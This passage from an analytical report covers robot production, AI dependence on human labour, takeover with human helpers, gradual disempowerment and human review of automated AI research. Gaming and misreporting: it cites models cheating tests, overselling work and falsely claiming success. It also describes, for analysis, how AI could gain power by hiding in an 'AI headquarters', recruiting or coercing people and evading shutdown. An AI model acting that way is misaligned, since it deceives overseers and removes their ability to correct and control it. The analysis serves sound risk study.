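The number of working robots passes 100 million early in year 13 if none wear out, and early in year 14 if each lasts only one year. The difference is just one year because, when output doubles annually, about half of all the robots ever built are less than a year old.

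Durability matters far more once growth stops. Keeping 100 million robots at work would take 100 million new ones every year if they lasted one year, but only 5 million if they lasted twenty. Denain and Rivière's figures for making 10 million robots a year imply that making 100 million a year would take about 200 enormous factories and between 400,000 and 1.2 million workers, or robots able to replace them. If robots lasted only a week and nobody could repair them, factories would have to produce 5.2 billion a year. Production would reach that level in year 19 at this rate of growth, but it's hard to believe anyone would pay for it.

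The date depends much more on how quickly output doubles. The total passes 100 million in year 7 if output doubles every six months, but not until year 24 if it doubles every two years. So Lee's argument about repair is more a reason to doubt that companies would keep buying enough robots to sustain a given rate of growth than a reason to expect a delay if they did.

A shortage of parts could also slow production. Denain and Rivière find that most components are plentiful, but humanoids need precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The planetary and cycloidal reducers now made each year would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids if they were used for nothing else. Production in the example reaches that limit in year 6. But Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold.

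They also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that ordinary people run the expansion. Using robots to build robots would speed it up, mostly after the first waves of production.

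### The last 1% of the work

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire somebody for the rest. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and a person can carry parts to it. Automating the remainder can take a long time. Lee says Waymo's self-driving software was handling 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but predicting when it would handle 99.99% proved very difficult.

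Warehouses already work the way Lee describes. Rivière and Denain report that Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that stores and retrieves goods, calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers by itself, but an employee first has to bring the robot to the right place. Both machines are commercially useful but would be of little use in a world without people.

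The remaining work is also spread across the world. Suppose the chain takes 30 million people today and robots take over 99% of their work, leaving enough for 300,000 people. But if 100,000 sites each needed someone on hand at all hours, they would need about 500,000 people, since it takes around five to fill one post day and night. Many of them would have little to do, but the chain would still fail without them.

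Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess with separate, specialised programs. Later, models trained on very broad data learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time. She expects physical work to go the same way, with general-purpose robots taking on mining, maintenance and unfamiliar problems together, so that nobody has to build a separate machine for each.

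She also asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which robots do most of the physical work and AI directs about a thousand unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought such a society could exist a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but said it would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions. If a thousand bodies were enough, he argued, AI could use a thousand bad robots and replace them every time they broke. That seems right, and it means that if AI needed only a very small number of people, it would probably not need them for long.

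Robots' ability to handle unfamiliar situations matters most here, because a robot repair crew would face a slightly different fault every day. In February, Rivière and Denain found that developers rarely demonstrated this ability. Most robots had trained for a particular task and setting, and a skill shown on one lock or one shoe might not carry over to another.

### Know-how and profit in chip plants

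Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of people who work with particular machines.

Cotra gives two reasons why AI might avoid this problem. Companies could train AI on the know-how beforehand, since automating a skilled worker's job is profitable. AI might also become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

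Trial and error would have to be quick. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, half would be gone in under seven years, and only about 12% would be left after twenty. Lee thinks people might need decades to restart the plants. AI that took that long would have little computing power left for the work. Cotra's first reason is therefore the more important one, and it depends on companies recording what their specialists know while those specialists are still there.

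Collier thought that chip makers had a strong incentive to automate their plants. Lee was less sure, because although automation would save the salaries of thousands of workers, he doubted that it would make a plant run much faster. Cotra replied that the real profit would come from building more plants, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC cannot expand fast enough to meet the demand for AI chips. Lee accepted that more plants would be profitable, but suspected that expertise limits their number more than physical labour does.

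Both could be right. If a lack of expertise stops companies from building plants elsewhere, they have a good reason to train AI in it. Lee also said he did not know the industry well enough to have a strong view. The incentive is weaker further up the supply chain, where a small supplier of one valve or chemical may gain little from automating its last few workers. For those companies, Cotra's argument depends on robots already being cheap and general enough to use anywhere.

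### Biological and microscopic machines

AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra imagines highly intelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She suggests that AI might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which could double in number within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. AI of this kind would not need chip plants or quartz mines.

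Lee doesn't rule this out. He compares the human body to a bird. Engineers can build aeroplanes that outdo birds in some respects, but they are far from building one that flies as efficiently and can land on a branch. Steel and plastic may never match a hand that heals itself, and a technology that could match it might take decades to develop, even with very intelligent AI.

The disagreement is about how quickly systems far more intelligent than people could invent something radically new. There are no such systems to observe, so no benchmark or production figure bears on it. Cotra says it is hard to justify giving this route a very low probability, and the possibility makes her ten-year forecast depend less on robots than Lee's does.

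### What robots could do by late 2026

Some robot skills have arrived much sooner than experts expected. The roboticist Benjie Holson created the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of challenges such as hanging up a dress shirt and opening a door with a key, when he thought home robots were 15 years away. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that robots beat the test within months. They were not reliable, though, and Rivière and Denain give an average success rate of about 52% for the company Physical Intelligence on its Olympic tasks.

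In November Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this type. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate for closing a toolbox rose from 0% to 93%, and for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

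The same model controlled humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, while a second model kept track of the overall job. The robots moved metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many trials there were or how long each took. If the 96% applies to single brackets, a robot that handled one a minute would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. That rate is tolerable when people are nearby, but an unattended factory would need other robots to find and correct every mistake.

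Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code they wrote. They then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor belt, and every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into a washing machine.

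The scenes were new, so this is better evidence about unfamiliar settings than most demonstrations. But it comes only from a simulation, where motors don't wear out.

Robots have begun improving much faster. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November. Playground stresses that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. An 80% success rate is far below the 99% or more that Rivière and Denain report for robots in commercial warehouses.

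Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, found that GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models, was slow at controlling robots because it had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. It is also far too large to run on board a robot, so the robot needs a connection to a data centre. That is fine in a kitchen, but a robot sent to repair a power or data line might lose its connection because of the fault it was sent to fix, so it would need a smaller onboard model as a backup.

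### How many robots there are

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one research firm that counted 19,100 shipments worldwide and another that counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives a still higher figure from another Chinese industry body.

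Even the lowest count exceeds the estimate for all of 2025, so output is growing faster than in the worked example. Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that measure, the 2026 evidence supports Cotra's view.

It would favour her more if the robots were doing useful work. Denain and Rivière say that people buy most humanoids for research or marketing, and that the current growth rate is probably anomalous. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, finds that production has exceeded proven demand, and that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify that production. Shipment figures don't show whether they can, because a robot that broke down after dancing at a trade fair counts the same as one that worked all year.

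## Whether control could be lost while AI still depends on people

In late 2026, robots cannot run a power station or a chip plant without people. Some argue that humans could not lose control of AI until machines learn to do that work, because AI would still need human workers. If they are right, Lee's median forecast of 50 years would leave plenty of time to prepare.

### What dependence protects

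The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, replied in a post that the AI would lose too, because nobody would be left to run the power grid or replace its chips, which last about five to seven years. An AI with long-term goals would be risking all of them on its untested ability to do that work itself.

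AI Impacts adds that such tests would be hard to hide, because people would notice an AI making chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. That is a good point about an AI working in secret, but Cotra expects companies to automate chip plants openly, for profit. An AI system would then only have to wait until they had finished.

A 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied extinction more directly, using three scenarios that involved nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). It concluded that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could do enormous damage if it had access to critical systems and the authority to make decisions. Extinction would require a person or an AI system to aim for it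 and overcome major constraints. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, says one of these constraints is that the AI would have to survive without human support. He considers extinction possible but extremely difficult, and sees pandemics as a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change (ConsumerAffairs, *RAND Scientist*).

The discussion so far has been about extinction. An AI system that needed people would have a strong reason to keep them alive, but no reason to leave them in charge. Alexey Turchin writes in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that without robots, AI could either kill everybody and itself, or rule by enslaving people. He says it needs robots that can work without humans only if it wants to rule a world without people.

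The dependence argument has gaps even as a claim about extinction. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not care about its own survival. An AI could also misjudge what it can do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist, and an AI that overestimated its robots could make the far worse mistake of killing people it still needed.

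### Rulers and the people they need

Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. Around 1900, roughly a thousand senior officials of the Indian Civil Service governed about 300 million people, relying on Indian soldiers, clerks, railway workers and taxpayers for almost everything. Gandhi built a movement on withdrawing that cooperation. His first nationwide campaign began in 1920, but India became independent only in 1947, after a world war had also weakened Britain. Indians had leverage the whole time, but for most of that period they could not use it well enough to end British rule.

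*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of this leverage. In its model, people produce something the AI wants, such as zinc. If they expect the AI to steal the zinc, they produce very little, so the AI does better by paying them, even in advance. An AI that enslaved people would still have a reason to provide food, education and healthcare if it was patient and these raised output in the long run. This restraint may disappear once the AI is self-sufficient. The model gives a plausible reason to expect an AI to treat people better while they are useful to it, but people it enslaved would have lost control even if it treated them well.

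*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) sets a limit on what people could gain by bargaining with an AI that does not care about them. If the AI could produce 95% as much without people as with them, it would give them at most 5% of the resources, because their cooperation accounts for only 5% of its output. Competition for human help can raise people's share towards that limit but not above it. Individual workers also have almost no leverage if many others could replace them, however much the AI needs somebody to do the job.

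### Taking power without robots

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could gain power over humanity without superintelligence. He sets aside why AI systems would try to overthrow humanity and assumes that they coordinate to do so. He also assumes that each can do what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer.

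He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The calculations used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could instead run about 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money to rent more computers, and they could do research to make themselves cheaper to run.

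Those figures are for a system built around 2036. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's present computers are equivalent to 20 million researchers, which is much lower but still about ten times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves. The comparison overstates the AI's strength, though, because AI systems, unlike soldiers, all stop working when someone turns off the electricity to the building they run in.

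Karnofsky agrees that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for AI. He thinks AI systems would therefore need an "AI headquarters", somewhere to run servers safely. A human ally could rent the servers, so that the authorities saw only an ordinary business. Or the AI systems could stay on a company's own machines and appear to still be doing the company's work. From either base they could earn money, recruit more people, develop weapons and spread to other sites, until attacking them would cause too many losses or be too uncertain to work.

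The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that large numbers of agents can cooperate, although those agents shared a goal only because they were taking the same test. The attack is much weaker evidence that AI systems could hide for long or set up a headquarters.

### Human helpers

In Karnofsky's scenario, people do the physical work that robots do in other scenarios. Some of them could be paid without knowing that their employer is an AI. A person might rent a warehouse or install a server for a client they have never met, as many contractors already do. However, leases and bank transfers leave records, and a contractor who becomes suspicious can call the police.

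People whom AI systems persuade to help them might know they are helping AI. Karnofsky imagines AI systems telling people, perhaps truthfully, that AI will probably end up in charge and will treat its allies better. Coercion would suit a few powerful targets, such as a political leader or the head of a company that runs many AI systems. Each threat is risky, because a victim who reports it could expose the whole plan.

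AI Impacts objects that an AI would need cooperation from everyone with the relevant skills worldwide, which is much harder than winning over a small group. But most of those people would not need persuading. A line worker who repairs a cable to restore her town's electricity also restores power to the local data centre. The AI would need deliberate help mainly from people who could protect it or switch it off.

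Turchin's own scenario also begins with people, as an AI takes over one country through a human front, such as a president who follows its advice. The AI then builds robots there and finally attacks everyone else. Turchin suggests building the robots might take around a year, which seems far too short given how long factories take to build. A slower build-up would give other countries more time to notice and respond. But the people of the first country would have lost control at the first step, while human workers were still doing nearly everything.

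### Who could refuse

Suppose AI systems have gained that kind of power and want to keep it. Cotra guessed that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people. Suppose the number is 30 million and falls as robots improve.

If AI depends on 30 million people, they have enormous leverage in principle. A general strike would stop the data centres, but it would also cut off hospitals and water pumps, and the strikers' own families would suffer first. A miner who stopped digging quartz would achieve nothing alone and might not know that the quartz was for chips. A strike at the chip plants would take effect slowly. If a tenth of AI's chips failed each year, a three-month strike at every chip plant in the world would reduce AI's computing power by less than 3%.

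Only the few people who control the electricity supply could act quickly. A government could order grid operators to disconnect the data centres, which might take only several hundred people. This works if the government knows what is happening, is still free to give the order, and can bear the loss of whatever else those data centres run. OpenAI took twelve days to find out what its own agents were doing. A government that used the same AI systems for its payments and police might hesitate for much longer.

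Now suppose that robots do 99% of the work and AI needs only 300,000 people. The general public would no longer have any needed labor to withhold. Paying 300,000 people a million dollars each would cost $300 billion, whereas paying 30 million people that much would have cost $30 trillion, about what the United States produces in a year. These specialists could still bring the system down if few others had their skills. But they would be among the best-paid people in the world and might bargain only for themselves, leaving everyone else dependent on their goodwill.

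If the AI needed only 5,000 workers, the same pay would cost $5 billion, and the AI could guard or threaten each worker individually. But 5,000 people could agree among themselves much more easily than 30 million could, and each refusal to work would do more damage, so the AI would have a strong reason to replace them quickly.

People could still fight an AI that did not need them, for example by cutting cables or attacking substations, so the AI would need police or soldiers, human or robotic, to stop them. But long before AI became self-sufficient, most people would lose the peaceful leverage that comes from being needed.

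### Gradual disempowerment

Most people could lose their leverage over large institutions without any AI system trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that these institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but also, less obviously, because the institutions need human work and thought to function. Reports such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* have since brought the idea to a wider public.

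In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and companies have less reason to make what former workers want.

Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise while people are still needed for the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. People could therefore be earning more than ever shortly before they lose most of their bargaining power.

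States depend on people for taxes, administration and force. Suppose workers and consumers provide 80 of every 100 dollars a government raises, and companies provide the other 20. If AI profits increase the companies' payments to 320 dollars, workers and consumers will see their share of revenue fall to 20% without anyone's wages falling. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, a risk that a government with automated forces would not face.

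Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and rely less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have funded extensive public services with oil money while giving citizens little say. Those two countries are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people might struggle to get food or energy even while the economy grew.

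Culture is tied to people less directly. An ideology that ruined its followers' lives usually declined as their communities failed, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can write, spread and act on ideas themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. Those people would then depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on them for taxes.

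Habit makes this harder to reverse. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who stay independent of AI, which puts them at a disadvantage except when AI fails. As failures become rarer, more people rely on AI, and fewer are left who could restrain it. The model relies on natural selection over human generations, which is much too slow to matter here, but budget pressure could have the same effect within a few years. A hospital whose AI fails every month will keep staff who can manage without it, but if the AI fails only once in twenty years, keeping them will seem wasteful.

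Gradual disempowerment requires broader automation than a sudden takeover, because AI has to replace people in most of the roles that give them influence, including many physical ones. A takeover requires enough copies of an AI that is good at a limited set of things, such as hacking, planning and persuasion.

### Whether voters and owners would keep control

Tom Davidson doubts that the slow route would disempower everybody. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that when wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the capital, and the owners are people. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Presidents and chief executives would keep their formal powers, and well-aligned AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson thinks it more likely that a few people would end up with nearly all the power. He guesses that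 everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge challenges the point about ownership. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. Within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, often peacefully. The highest returns came from factories and railways, and most of those returns went to new owners. People who own today's companies could likewise miss out on whatever becomes valuable in an AI economy.

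Commenters on Millidge's post found two weaknesses in the comparison. First, many heirs of the old nobility are still rich, so losing dominance did not mean losing everything. Second, the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were working for themselves. If every industrialist and worker had been devoted to making the aristocrats richer, which is roughly what aligned AI would do for its owners, the aristocrats might have kept their position. The second point seems decisive if alignment works. If alignment only partly works, owners would be relying on AI systems whose loyalty they could not check.

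Replying to critics on LessWrong, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* expects the question of AI rights to matter most, and thinks the present arrangement will begin to break down there. If people let AI systems own property, taxes and share ownership would protect people much less. Another co-author, David Duvenaud, admitted in an interview with Robert Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small income forever. He worries that they would be very vulnerable, because they would head a machine economy that they did not understand and in which they were useless.

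*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* describes eight ways people could permanently lose power even if they knew how to build AI that accepts shutdown and had superhuman advisers that were not scheming against them. Being able to shut an AI down does not help if the people who can do so prefer to leave it running.

The sociological objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that these scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths, since the European Union, China and the United States have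 very different institutions.

Resistance is likely, and any forecast that leaves it out is incomplete. But strikes succeed when employers need the strikers. The screenwriters had leverage because studios could not yet make good television without them, and a strike ten years later might fail. Differences between countries could help if some found a better arrangement, or hurt if the countries that kept people in charge fell behind.

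Davidson thinks a gradual problem would give society time to understand it and respond, possibly with AI's help. *Position* recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early seems safer, because people would be losing their means of responding, such as votes and strikes. Norway offers some encouragement, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

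If a few owners direct AI that obeys them, as Davidson expects, the rest of the population has lost power to those owners rather than to AI. But the rest of the population would have few ways to intervene if the owners later lost control of the AI.

### How much automation each route requires

| Route | What AI would have to do | What people could still be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Brief loss of control inside a company | Long computer tasks, with poor supervision | Almost everything else |
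| Takeover with human helpers | Much of the work people can do remotely, in very many copies | Nearly all physical work |
| Relative disempowerment | Enough work that companies and governments no longer rely mainly on people | Many physical and personal jobs |
| Absolute disempowerment | Nearly all important work, including policing and administration | Little that institutions need |
| Extinction that AI survives | Everything in its own supply chain, at least adequately | Nothing |
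| Extinction that destroys AI too | Create and release a sufficiently deadly weapon, perhaps with human help | Everything, until the attack |

The first route has already happened. Karnofsky thinks the level of ability he describes would be enough for the second, but a takeover might succeed with less if the AI already worked inside an important institution. Absolute disempowerment does not require self-sufficient AI, since an economy could do without most people's labour and still need a few people for jobs such as climbing electricity poles.

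A takeover with human helpers matters most for timing, because humanity could lose control of its future this way while robots were still bad at repairing things. AI systems would have to avoid discovery until they were hard to stop, so people's best protection in that period would be being able to understand what the systems were doing.

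## When people can no longer judge automated research

People could have the final say over every decision at an AI company and still lose control of its research if they could no longer tell whether the results were sound. For example, if a manager approves a new training method because of a convincing report that an AI wrote and nobody can check, the AI has in effect made the decision.

People can lose the ability to judge automated research when there is too much of it to review, when it is too hard to assess, or when they leave the reviewing to AI systems that make the same mistakes as the systems that did the research.

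### Too much to review

Imagine a company whose reviewers can check 500 research results a week and catch 80% of the serious flaws in them. One result in 1,000 has such a flaw, for instance a safety test that any model would pass. While the company produces 500 results a week, the reviewers check them all. On average, they catch 0.4 flaws a week and miss 0.1, which adds up to about five missed flaws a year.

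Then AI raises output to 4,000 results a week. The reviewers still check 500 and catch 0.4 flaws a week, but the company now misses 3.6, or about 187 a year. The reviewers' records would not show this, because the reviewers check as many results and find as many flaws as before.

| Results produced and checked each week | Flaws caught | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 produced, all checked | 0.4 | 0.1 |
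| 4,000 produced, 500 checked at random | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 4,000 produced, 1,000 checked at random | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 4,000 produced, riskiest 500 checked (containing half the flaws) | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 4,000 produced, riskiest 1,000 checked (containing three quarters of the flaws) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 4,000 produced, all checked | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Tools that double reviewers' speed make little difference if the reviewers choose results at random. Choosing the riskiest results works better, but only if somebody knows where the risk is. Flaws of a kind nobody has thought of will mostly be in results that look safe, so reviewers who choose this way will tend to miss them.

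Even if the reviewers checked everything, they would miss eight times as many flaws as at the start, because they overlook a fifth of the flaws they check for. To get back to missing only 0.1 flaws a week, they would have to check all 4,000 results and catch 97.5% of the flaws. More careful AI would also help, but with 500 random checks a week, the flaw rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 36,000.

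Reviewers can also cope with too much work by reading less closely. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of this in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, the same share as before. But by June 2026 their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes where AI had left a trace.

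Together, these figures suggest that reviewers were writing perhaps 10% to 30% more comments on about three times as much code. That is roughly what one would expect if people had a fixed amount of attention to give, but it could also be because AI-written code is longer for the same function or contains fewer small errors. Human review declined most clearly for accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but the share later fell below 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

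Nobody has published similar figures for the leading companies, but some of their staff describe a further stage, in which people have largely stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the work that AI "leads" is also less reassuring than it may sound, because the definition requires a person to supervise and correct the work and approve the results, but not to understand them.

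### Whether checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. If research were like this, human reviewers could keep judging AI's work long after they could no longer do it themselves.

Mathematics is the best example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about twelve working years. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*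 (2026). With a proof of this kind, people still have to check that the final theorem states what it should and that the proof relies on no improper assumptions, but a computer can check the rest.

Parts of AI research are fairly easy to check. If an agent reports that its new code trains a model 5% faster, an engineer can run the code and time it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt called AI research and development "pretty verifiable" because AI systems can try one thing after another and see whether various scores improve.

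Research is much harder to check when its success can be seen only later. An agent might propose a training method and predict that it will keep a model honest even once the model is far more capable than any today. Researchers can test the method on current models, but they then have to judge how far the results will hold for the more capable model.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls work with clear criteria for success "crisp" and work without them "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement of them is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until further experiments corrected them. Alignment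 researchers may not be able to correct their mistakes in time, because a company that trusts an overoptimistic safety assessment could deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

Existing models also tend to be least reliable on the work that is hardest to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures from spring 2026, which show that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

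AI can speed up the research that makes models more capable while people still have trouble judging whether its safety research is any good. A company could then accurately measure how fast its models were improving without being able to measure well whether they were safe.

### Ten failures with measurable fixes

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI can do alignment research when success is easy to measure. They chose ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and inventing facts. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model.

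Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After another copy of Claude approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results and tried again.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method closed. It was combined across benchmarks as a geometric mean, which makes it hard to succeed while neglecting a benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

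The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, the top method also improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

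The comparison favored the agents, mainly because they could test and revise their ideas and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would probably be about 8 points above the average. Luck of that size could not explain a gap of 65 points on deception, but the researchers' inability to revise could explain much of it. Chen and colleagues see the result as a case for dividing the work rather than as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, AI find promising methods and people refine them.

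An earlier experiment by Anthropic had a similar outcome. Nine agents worked on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. In 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000, they closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct labels.

In both experiments, people decided how to measure success before the agents started, so they did not have to assess hundreds of methods one by one. This handles the volume of work effectively, but it makes the quality of the benchmarks critical, and judging whether a deception benchmark measures the kinds of deception that matter is a fuzzy task.

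### Judging what is worth doing

Research also requires choosing which ideas to pursue, and no benchmark can settle that choice in advance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could make such choices as well as people. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

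The researchers comparing the proposals at first agreed on which of two was better only an estimated 53% of the time, close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements in which they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. For these pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time.

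The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. This was barely distinguishable from guessing, because with only 92 pairs each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the best models at other kinds of work. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near it. Differences of a few points mean little on such a small test, but there is no sign that models are improving at it as they have at mathematics and programming.

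TASTE reveals at least as much about people as about AI. It includes only the clearest cases, and most research decisions are less clear. If experts initially agree 53% of the time, a company can't easily tell whether an AI's choice of direction is bad or just different from what one of its researchers would have chosen.

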